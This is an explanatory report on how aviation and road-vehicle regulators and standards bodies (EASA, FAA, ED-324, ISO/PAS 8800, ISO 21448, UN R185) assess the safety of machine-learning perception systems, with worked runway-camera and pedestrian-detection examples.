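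Moving a trained network onto an aircraft can change its behaviour. Developers often train with high-precision numbers and then round the weights so that the network runs on a smaller onboard computer. Suppose the system accepts a box as a runway when its confidence score is at least 0.50. If rounding lowers one runway's score from 0.51 to 0.49, the onboard version misses a runway that the trained version found. The developer therefore has to document each transformation and show that it did not degrade the model. If the onboard computer later changes, the developer has to reassess which evidence still holds.

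Explainability serves two groups. Developers and certifiers need enough information to investigate why a network produced an output, and a heatmap that highlights the influential parts of an image may help. Pilots need information they can use during an approach, such as whether the runway marking is reliable at that moment. EASA also expects recorded data for monitoring the system in service and investigating accidents. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when developers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic.

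A heatmap is weak evidence for certification. It may usefully reveal that a network reacts to the approach lights instead of the runway, but a heatmap centred on the runway does not show that the network will detect the next runway.

### From guidance to rules

The Concept Paper is not a regulation. EASA says that its objectives are usable but are not definitive or detailed guidance, and that following them does not guarantee approval. They can still become binding on an individual applicant through a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority may impose when existing rules do not adequately address a design's novel features.

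EASA introduced a certification condition for machine learning in April 2022, after manufacturers of small aeroplanes or their suppliers had proposed to include neural networks in projects already under certification. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires an applicant to comply with every applicable objective in the first Concept Paper and plan development accordingly. EASA justified the condition by pointing to gaps in how the existing specifications covered explainability and ethics. It did not claim that the specifications lacked a basis for requiring safe performance.

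EASA is now preparing a general rule. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for public comment. The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to EASA's terms of reference, the rulemaking is based on Concept Paper Issue 2, whose objectives are described above.

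The main change is to the material's legal role. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA considers the most significant novelty to be a single framework for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors. Until now, applicants have met the objectives through project-specific arrangements. The new framework would apply the same general specifications to aircraft designers, air traffic services and other regulated organisations, with separate rules adapting the framework to each field.

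AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes a proposal for data-driven systems that assist people or work with them, as at Levels 1 and 2. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Its scope remains close to that of Issue 2.

EASA has also reorganised the ethics objectives. Waller's slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* matches them to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Some objectives are unchanged, while overreliance on AI moves to human factors and interaction with AI moves to explainability. Overreliance is a safety concern for the runway camera because a pilot who has seen a correct marking on 500 approaches may stop checking it.

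Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* said that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write the general framework into the rules for individual aviation fields. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal. There was still no final decision.

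Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers operations where the human is remote or absent, so it goes well beyond the functions in NPA 2025-07.

### ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard

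EASA's objectives state what an applicant must show. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324) that explains how to show it.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, describes a draft standard for airborne equipment and air traffic systems, including equipment for uncrewed aircraft. The first issue covers only supervised-learning models that do not change in service. It goes no higher than assurance level C for airborne equipment and comparable levels for ground systems. Engineers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they may not use the standard if the result is level A or B. The standard also excludes information security and human factors.

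The process starts when system engineers, working under ARP4754B, assign requirements to a machine-learning constituent, the standard's term for the learned component. Engineers assure the constituent's models and data processing as a single entity. It can contain several software and hardware items or be part of one item. For the runway camera, it might include the program that resizes each image, the network, and the program that turns the network's boxes into a runway position. Assessing them together makes sense because a good network will fail if the resizing program distorts the image.

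Developers then define the constituent's requirements and architecture, prepare its data, and design and train the model. They also validate the requirements, in the aviation sense, and verify that the data and trained model meet them. Programmers implement the trained model under DO-178C, while hardware engineers follow DO-254, the hardware counterpart.

Under DO-178C, programmers can show that the code matches the design they received, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checks on individual items cannot establish whether the onboard model still matches the trained one. Engineers have to run the integrated software or system and compare its behavior with the trained model's. This comparison connects the performance evidence, which comes largely from the trained model, to the product that will fly.

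The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with reaching performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are compatible if "correct" applies to the model as a whole. If the requirement is 95% recall and the network achieves 96%, it is correct, though it misses 4% of runways. After a particular miss, a certifier would have no coding defect to ask the developer to fix. The case for certification would depend entirely on whether 95% was a safe requirement and whether the tests measured recall under the right conditions.

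The standard has not been published. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, have a target of June 2027, so developers may have the standard for some months before they see its official examples.

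This delay affects EASA's own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern was whether ED-324 would arrive in time to support its rulemaking. EASA also wanted the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic services, address the whole path from data to implementation, and draw on experience from several kinds of project. The FAA's objection concerned what kind of evidence should count most.

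### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contrast this with EASA's practice of writing general guidance first. The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap contains principles rather than detailed certification rules. Applicants use existing processes where they can, and the FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record a certification problem and the agreed way to resolve it.

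One of the roadmap's principles distinguishes learned AI, whose weights stay fixed in service after training ends, from learning AI, which continues to change during operation. Initial FAA approvals will cover learned systems.

A learned system keeps the weights it was tested with, so the developer's test results apply to the network that flies. If a runway camera instead adjusted its weights after every landing, the aircraft would carry a different network after the first adjustment. That network might be better on the dry runways it had just seen but worse on wet ones. The developer would need evidence that no permitted adjustment could make the network unsafe, or a way to test every new version before use.

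EASA has made the same choice by limiting its first approvals to offline training. Proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, but this does not by itself reverse the choice, because developers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and fix its weights before installation.

The agencies differ more over evidence. The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model. An applicant would turn each one into requirements and provide evidence from the deployed system.

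| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Distance between the predicted and labelled runway edges |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Output at 2 km visibility, and in fog beyond the limit |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model is in use | Miss rate expected across the ODD |
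| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence that the miss rate is below the limit |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Movement of the box when noise is added |
| Data completeness | Coverage of valid inputs by the data | Images across the permitted distances and sun positions |

(Precision in this list differs from the share of boxes that are right, its usual meaning in object detection.)

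Under the FAA's definition, a network that misses a wet runway at sunset, within its ODD, is still showing "intended behaviour", because the miss counts towards the expected error. Other engineers would call the miss unintended behaviour if nobody had anticipated it. Developers who want approval from both authorities need to state which meaning they are using. Otherwise, an argument that a system has no unintended behaviour could leave out the most dangerous errors.

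The FAA's focus on the finished product can help reveal a poor network that came from a careful process, which a certifier who examines only process records might miss. But product tests depend on how the test data were chosen. If developers tested on images from the same flights they used for training, recall would look too high, and the certifier would need records of how they divided the data to discover this. Either kind of evidence is weak without the other. EASA's objectives also call for performance results on independent data, so the two agencies' approaches differ in emphasis.

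The FAA and EASA normally recognise much of each other's certification work because both accept standards such as DO-178C. They have no shared standard for machine learning, so a manufacturer whose aircraft fly internationally may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and mutually accepted special conditions until ED-324 is ready.

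### Low-criticality functions and approvals so far

Applicants have the clearest route to certification at level D, where a failure has only a minor effect. The 2022 analysis of low-criticality airborne systems found that existing standards could be enough at this level for networks that no longer learn. ED-324 would add a specific method for levels C and D. The FAA also favours starting with less critical functions, and sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience.

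The Collins Aerospace altitude adviser, which leaves the decision to the pilot, followed this route. Collins and the FAA chose this low-risk function as a trial to work out what evidence to ask for. The resulting issue paper sets out a method of compliance for several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet all the normal requirements of its assurance level. The case is a limited precedent for vision because the adviser does not interpret images.

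The use cases in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 include two functions much closer to the runway camera, a visual landing guidance system developed with the company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing. EASA and its partners applied parts of the guidance to these systems as demonstrations, not approvals. EASA has also applied its objectives case by case to formal applications from manufacturers and equipment suppliers.

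Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Waller lists visual traffic detection and visual landing among the concrete uses of AI in aviation but gives no certification date for either. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists no such approval among its recent work, although that list covers policy and research rather than certified products. Approval of a learned vision function therefore remains unconfirmed, as do the assurance level and pilot's role it would involve.

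Traffic detection is a plausible first case because the pilot must already look for other aircraft. If the system misses one, the pilot may still see it. A developer can use this to argue that a missed detection is less severe, but the argument depends on the pilot continuing to look. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much, and that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The developer has to show that the pilot has the time, information and training to catch the system's errors.

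The same reasoning limits the use of the runway camera. In clear weather, the pilot can compare the marking with the runway, so a wrong marking may do little harm. As visibility falls, the display becomes more useful but harder for the pilot to check. If a wrong marking would then be hazardous, the component needs level B, which both EASA's initial policy and the first issue of ED-324 exclude.

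## Functional insufficiency in road-vehicle standards

Road-vehicle engineers handle functional insufficiencies, the hazardous limits of a function that works as built, under a different standard from the one for faults.

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at 50 km/h at dusk, and a woman in a dark coat steps into the road. The camera is clean, the computer is working properly, and the network's weights are the ones the developer tested. The network gives the woman a confidence score of 0.42, below the detection threshold of 0.50, so it outputs no bounding box and the car does not brake.

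Suppose instead that water in a connector had corrupted the image. A mechanic could find the water and restore the car to its design by replacing the connector. The car in the first case already matches its design, and every identical car would miss the same woman.

ISO 26262 covers the wet connector, while the failure to detect the woman falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO acknowledges that such an insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault. But the measures in ISO 26262 are meant to find departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, so they would not find this problem.

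A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. For example, the specification is insufficient if the requirements never mentioned people in dark clothes in poor light, and performance is insufficient if they did but the camera or network could not meet them. The distinction matters because more training will not fix a missing requirement, but it is hard to draw for a learned component because the training images are part of the specification.

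### Triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles.

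For the woman at dusk, the triggering condition is low light combined with a dark coat. It activates the network's weakness and produces an output insufficiency, here a missing box. The car may then keep going, which is the hazardous behaviour. If no other sensor would make the car brake, the network has a single-point functional insufficiency. If the radar would normally detect her, harm requires the radar to fail too, so the insufficiency is multiple-point.

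Drivers can also contribute through misuse. ISO treats switching on a motorway function in a city as direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system is indirect misuse, because the sleeping driver can't correct an error they might otherwise have caught, but didn't cause it.

Triggering conditions are often more specific than the attributes of an ODD, which might have a band for dusk but is unlikely to have one for coat colour. A developer who tests only the listed conditions can therefore test dusk thoroughly and still miss the combination of dusk and coat colour that triggers a failure. UL, an American safety organisation, similarly notes that a model's failure to detect an animal on the road may reveal a gap in the specification.

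### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples apply this division to the pedestrian detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in a pale coat at noon | A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, after testers find the problem |
| Unknown | A pedestrian in fancy dress whom the network would detect, though nobody has checked | A pedestrian carrying a large mirror whom the network would miss, though nobody has checked |

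Developers begin with the known scenarios. They analyse the design for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle against them. When they find a hazardous scenario, they can improve the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver. To make the dark-coat scenario harmless, they might add a thermal camera or remove dusk from the ODD.

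Developers search for unknown scenarios by driving long distances on public roads, varying simulations and looking for behaviour they did not predict. Once they discover a scenario, they can deal with it. Testing is meant to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion states the tolerable risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and developers may derive it from traffic statistics. A validation target is a result that supports the claim that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a given length with no hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets.

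The picture of shrinking areas can mislead in two ways. First, a single common scenario may carry more risk than a thousand rare ones, so the number of remaining scenarios is a poor measure of safety. Second, retraining can undo earlier progress. A network that learns to detect pedestrians in dark coats may become worse at detecting children on scooters, and the developer will not know until someone repeats the old tests.

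### Why a low fault rating is not enough

A function can get the lowest rating under ISO 26262 and still have a hazardous insufficiency. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show this with a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-free driving. The driver accepts, and the car steers out of its lane.

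Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm rated the possible injuries as severe, the situation as uncommon and the event as normally controllable by the driver. Under ISO 26262, this combination requires only ordinary quality management. Their SOTIF assessment used the same severity and controllability ratings, but because both were above zero, they had to assess the remaining risk. They conclude that developers should not exempt a perception component from SOTIF assessment because of its ISO 26262 rating for faults. Their argument is strongest for hands-off driving, where the low rating assumes that the driver can control the event, even though the driver may not know the limits of the ODD.

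### ISO/PAS 8800 and the learned component

ISO 21448 applies to perception with or without machine learning. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for the learned parts, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. It applies to series-production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

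A pedestrian detector needs all three documents, but some systems need only two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, and left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers analyse hazards for the whole vehicle under the other standards, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system. Developers refine these requirements using safety analyses, a definition of the inputs, and desired properties such as robustness. Later, they also take into account insufficiencies that appear in service.

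The input space is the range of inputs the model must handle, and defining it takes more detail than an ODD usually contains. "Dusk" might become a range of light levels at the road surface. The developer would also have to consider exposure time, dirt on the lens, a person's clothing and posture, and how much of the person a parked car hides.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, trace one such detail from a traffic scenario to a data requirement. In the scenario, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked cars. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. They find that the specification does not mention hidden areas that could contain people, so they add such areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to hidden pedestrians.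 The training set must therefore contain labelled hidden areas.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for data. Developers write requirements for a dataset, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. They also analyze how gaps in the dataset could affect safety. For the woman at dusk, they might require video of people in dark coats, recorded at specified light levels with the same type of camera that the car will use. Verification would check whether the recordings meet those requirements, and validation whether the dataset suits its purpose. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement must be linked to its data requirements in both directions. If an engineer later changes the lower limit of light, they can use these links to find which recordings are missing.

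### Metrics and thresholds

Clause 9.5.5 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design, and an annex lists typical metrics for machine learning. ISO sets no universal pass mark, so the developer has to choose what to measure, how to measure it and what value is good enough. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly.

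Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of such thresholds for a component that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. The component must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

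The first two figures are inconsistent if each calculation counts as a classification. Five calculations a second make 180,000 in ten hours, and an accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors rather than one. To reconcile the figures, the developer would have to define a classification as something longer, such as a whole stretch of road. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the figures as a proof of concept, but the mismatch shows how easily a threshold can look precise and still leave unclear what the system must do.

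Abbaspour and colleagues also give an overall target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 km, so the target is met only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. They would estimate the risk by testing and, if it was too high, tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

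ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken the limit on vehicle risk down into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not give them a way to do this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

### From a collision to a recall threshold

The derivation below works through that missing step for the car at dusk. Every figure is invented, and a manufacturer would have to justify each one it used.

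| Step | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The car keeps its speed with a pedestrian in its path | Collision at up to 50 km/h |
| Acceptance criterion | Limit on these collisions when driving at dusk | 1 in 100 million km |
| Exposure | A pedestrian steps out and only braking can prevent a collision | Once in 10,000 km, or 10,000 times in 100 million km |
| Whole vehicle | One collision is tolerable in 10,000 encounters | Failure in at most 1 in 10,000 |
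| Perception | Half the allowance, leaving half for planning and brakes | Failure in at most 1 in 20,000 |
| Camera | The car brakes if either sensor detects the pedestrian, and the radar misses 1 in 200 | The camera may miss 1 in 100 |

The camera must therefore detect 99% of these pedestrians, but the requirement must also specify a distance and a time for detection. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 m per second. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about 16 m, and a 0.3-second delay adds 4 m, so the car must recognise the pedestrian at least 20 m away. If she comes into view at 34 m, the network has one second to recognise her, which gives it ten chances at ten images a second.

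Suppose the tracking software needs three detections to confirm a pedestrian. The requirement is then that, in at least 99% of approaches on a dry road in light of 1 to 10 lux, the network shall detect the pedestrian in at least three of the ten images taken between 34 m and 20 m.

This is a threshold for approaches, and developers usually measure recall on images. If misses in successive images were independent, an image recall of *r* would have to satisfy:

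(1 − r)¹⁰ + 10r(1 − r)⁹ + 45r²(1 − r)⁸ ≤ 0.01

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two detections. A recall of about 62% is enough if misses are independent from one image to the next. If the network instead detects a given pedestrian in every image or misses her in all of them, the required recall rises to 99%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the required recall lies between these figures, and a developer who reports only image recall has not shown that the car meets the requirement. The developer can avoid this problem by counting approaches instead of images.

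The radar figure also depends on the two sensors missing pedestrians independently, since only then is it correct to multiply 1 in 100 by 1 in 200. A parked van could hide someone from both. If the radar misses one in five of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss 1 in 500, which is 40 times the allowance. Testing the network alone would not reveal these shared misses, or show whether pedestrians step out once in 10,000 km.

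The acceptance criterion also applies to dusk by itself, because in a limit averaged over all driving, good results at noon could offset a dangerous rate at dusk. Braking whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian will cause more false alarms, so the developer needs a separate limit on needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision.

### Architecture, argument and monitoring

The project can continue even if the network reaches only 97% in the stated condition, because ISO/PAS 8800 includes measures for the network's training and the design around it. ISO's August 2024 draft lists redundant architectures, detection of unfamiliar inputs, methods for matching confidence scores to actual accuracy, and extra training data made by altering existing images. A camera that missed 3 pedestrians in 100, paired with a radar that missed only 1 in 600, would meet the same overall limit, again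 provided that their misses were independent.

The developer then combines the evidence in an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system. In an example in ISO's draft, developers justify their confidence in the argument's assumptions, inferences and evidence. In the dusk case, the exposure figure is an assumption, the step from two sensors to one combined miss rate is an inference, and the measured recall is evidence. A certifier who checked only the recall, which is the easiest of the three for developers to measure, would leave the assumption and the inference unchecked.

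Monitoring after sale checks whether the safety argument still holds. ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, retraining and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a modified system needs approval again before it returns to operation. Suppose field data show that pedestrians step out once in 2,000 km instead of once in 10,000 km. The car meets five times as many of them, so to keep the same rate of misses per kilometre, the camera may miss only 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100. A network that passed with a 99% detection rate now needs 99.8%, so the evidence that supported its approval is no longer sufficient, even though its weights have not changed.

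Field data on misses are harder to collect, because a pedestrian the camera fails to detect does not appear in its output. Developers infer misses from other evidence, such as a radar detection with no matching bounding box or a driver who brakes suddenly.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 starts from the safety case for the whole vehicle. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) describes it as technology-neutral and designed for levels 4 and 5, where no driver is involved. The paper contrasts UL 4600 with ISO 26262 and the first version of ISO 21448, which it says were designed for vehicles under human supervision. ISO narrowed that difference in 2022 by extending ISO 21448 to all levels of driving automation.

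UL 4600 still adds a set of topics that the safety case must address and that an independent assessor can check, though it does not set the recall figure. In the dusk example, an assessor could ask whether the developer considered unusual clothing, how the case supports the claim that the two sensors fail independently, and which measurements in service would show that claim to be wrong.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. ISO published it in 2025, after ISO/PAS 8800, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out vehicle-level hazard analysis, and ISO names ISO/TS 5083 as one place for it. ISO/TS 5083 therefore helps connect the car's behaviour to the network's requirements.

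### Conformity and guidance

ISO writes standards but does not certify products. Private assessors may issue certificates, and what a certificate means depends on how much the standard requires.

| Document | Form | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | International Standard | Requirements for avoiding and controlling faults |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard | Its normative clauses, against risk limits that the developer has to justify |
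| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly Available Specification | Its requirements for conformity, met largely through a project-specific argument |
| UL 4600 | Standard for evaluating autonomous products | Whether the safety case covers the required topics and supports its claims |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical Specification | Mainly whether the developer followed its guidance |

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both contain requirements, but ISO describes the first as an argument framework with guidance and the second as industry-specific guidance. An assessor can confirm that a developer set a performance threshold for dusk, justified it and tested against it, but can't look up in either document whether 99%, for example, is the right threshold. A certificate is also not legal approval to sell or operate the vehicle.

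This may change, because ISO has marked both documents for revision. It lists a successor project for ISO 21448. For ISO/PAS 8800, it has registered projects for a series of standards, beginning with a vocabulary and a part on general requirements that would apply to any AI technology. Later parts could add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. The series would give assessors more to check, but the acceptable miss rate would still depend on the car and the street.

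### Does AI need its own safety standard?

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and several transport and technology companies, argue that standards and research separate AI risks from other risks too strictly. Much of the difficulty comes from the open environment, because developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, whether it uses a neural network or hand-written rules. In their example of the hidden pedestrian, the specification omitted the places where people might be, and a conventional program built to that specification would have the same gap.

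Nolte and colleagues respond to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's claim that machine learning "breaks the Vee" of conventional development. In Koopman's view, a disciplined design process gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Machine learning weakens the basis for that expectation, so the argument for safety has to rely more on the tests. Nolte and colleagues answer that the open environment weakens it too, and that careful analysis of the ODD and the car's behaviour can restore some of it.

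Their conclusion is more moderate than the question suggests. They accept that datasets, class labels and the opacity of large models create problems specific to AI, but they want one hazard analysis of the vehicle's behaviour, whatever the technology, followed by separate analyses of the possible causes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives them some support. It found that its statistical methods largely apply to any technology, although machine learning needs extra care over problems such as over-fitting, where a model performs well on the data it has seen and worse on new data.

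The two pedestrian examples in this section show the difference between the positions more clearly than the general argument does. Replacing the network with hand-written rules would not help the pedestrian behind the parked cars, because nobody specified the hidden area, but it would make a difference for the woman in the dark coat. An engineer could read a rule that requires a certain contrast between a person and the background and predict that it would fail at dusk. The network contains no rule that an engineer could read this way, so the developer has to find the weakness through data and tests.

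Koopman is therefore right about the loss of design evidence, but as Nolte and colleagues argue, this loss does not justify a separate hazard analysis for AI. ISO/PAS 8800 already follows this division by leaving vehicle hazards to the older standards and adding guidance on data and models, but it is weak on how to connect the two. Nolte and colleagues call for more research on turning vehicle-level safety measures into performance measures for AI components. The figures for this step in the dusk example had to be invented.

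## What vehicle authorities require before and after approval

A manufacturer that follows every standard in the previous section may still lack legal permission to sell a car. The law sets out who may put an automated driving system (ADS) on the road, what evidence must exist beforehand, and who can order changes afterwards.

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body in which governments write common vehicle rules, adopted two regulations with closely matching content, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

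### Two texts under two treaties

WP.29 needed two texts because its members belong to two treaties. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains the difference. R185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which serves places that require approval before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Its members recognise each other's approvals. GTR 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, none of which joined the 1958 Agreement. GTR 26 has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

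Parties to the 1998 Agreement still take on a duty when they adopt a text. Each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A party that finds it can't do so tells WP.29 why in writing.

R185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027 for every party that has neither objected nor given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. This timetable conflicts with UN News's report, on the day of the vote, that the rules would enter into force in about a month. Governments can opt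 out of UN regulations, so Mondaq's description of them as binding needs qualification.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The first requirement is that the manufacturer run a safety management system, an organised set of responsibilities and procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. This management system covers the ADS from design to the end of its service life, and auditors examine it. According to Mondaq, the obligations also extend to suppliers and software developers, so a manufacturer that buys a pedestrian detector from another firm still needs evidence about how that firm built it.

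The second concerns the ODD. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the American state officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing, summarised the draft's requirements in comments to NHTSA. The manufacturer must define the places and road types where the system can operate, the weather, light and traffic density in which it has validated safe operation, and the scenarios the system can handle. The ADS must also handle reaching the limits of its ODD, which can mean stopping the car safely.

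The manufacturer then has to show how the system behaves in three kinds of situation. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* explains them, and the car driving itself through a town at dusk illustrates each one:

- In a nominal situation, the car drives along the street while pedestrians stay on the pavement.
- In a critical situation, the woman in the dark coat steps out and the car must act promptly to avoid hitting her.
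- In a failure situation, water in a connector corrupts the camera image and the system can no longer do its job properly.

ISO covers faults in one standard and functional insufficiencies in another, while R185 requires a single argument that covers both. For perception, this means that a working camera's failure to detect a person counts as a critical situation, and the manufacturer can't dismiss it on the grounds that no part failed.

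The safety case must support the claim that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The evidence comes from three sources, which the regulation calls pillars: simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests.

Simulation must meet extra conditions because a manufacturer can produce millions of simulated kilometres cheaply. The virtual test environment has to meet credibility criteria, and a late change recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For example, if a simulator shows dark fabric at dusk with more contrast than a real camera would record, the network will detect pedestrians in simulation that it would miss on the road. The manufacturer would have to identify that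 limitation and use track or road tests for dusk instead.

Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the framework's main requirements. Like the FAA and EASA in their first approvals, vehicle authorities want the network on the road to be the one the manufacturer tested.

### "Reasonable coverage" of the ODD

Several provisions of R185 require the manufacturer to show that its tests cover the ODD. Foretellix lists seven, four of which are in the table. The company sells software for measuring such coverage and so benefits from a strict reading, which makes its quotations from the regulation more useful than its commentary.

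| Provision | Requirement, as Foretellix quotes or paraphrases it |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) | Test plans must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the methodology, metrics and targets used |
| Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) | Test evidence must give reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events where the vehicle will operate, including conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
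| Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case |
| Annex 7, section 2.2 | Coverage can be measured on the scenarios used as test inputs and on the abilities the system demonstrates |

Annex 7 matters because a list of scenarios can look complete even when the system performs badly in some of them. If the manufacturer of the dusk car ran 500 scenarios with pedestrians at dusk and the car failed to brake in 40, the tests would cover dusk conditions without showing that the car can avoid pedestrians in them.

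Real-road tests are one of the three pillars, so driving counts as evidence under the regulation, and Foretellix goes too far when it tells developers that "miles driven is not evidence". But a large distance is weak evidence by itself, because a manufacturer could drive a million kilometres in California sunshine and learn little about how the system performs at dusk in the rain.

None of the seven provisions, as Foretellix presents them, specifies how much coverage is reasonable. The manufacturer chooses the metric and the target, and the authority decides whether to accept them. The coverage figure can also change a great deal depending on how developers calculate it.

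### No threshold for perception

The regulation does not appear to set a minimum performance in each condition, which makes reasonable coverage harder to judge. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the GTR as an evidence-based framework with no single bright-line performance metric. The provisions that Foretellix lists contain no minimum recall, maximum miss rate or required detection distance. The GTR's annexes do contain numbers, but those in a May 2026 amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs concern braking during a fallback manoeuvre (4 m/s²) and the recording of images.

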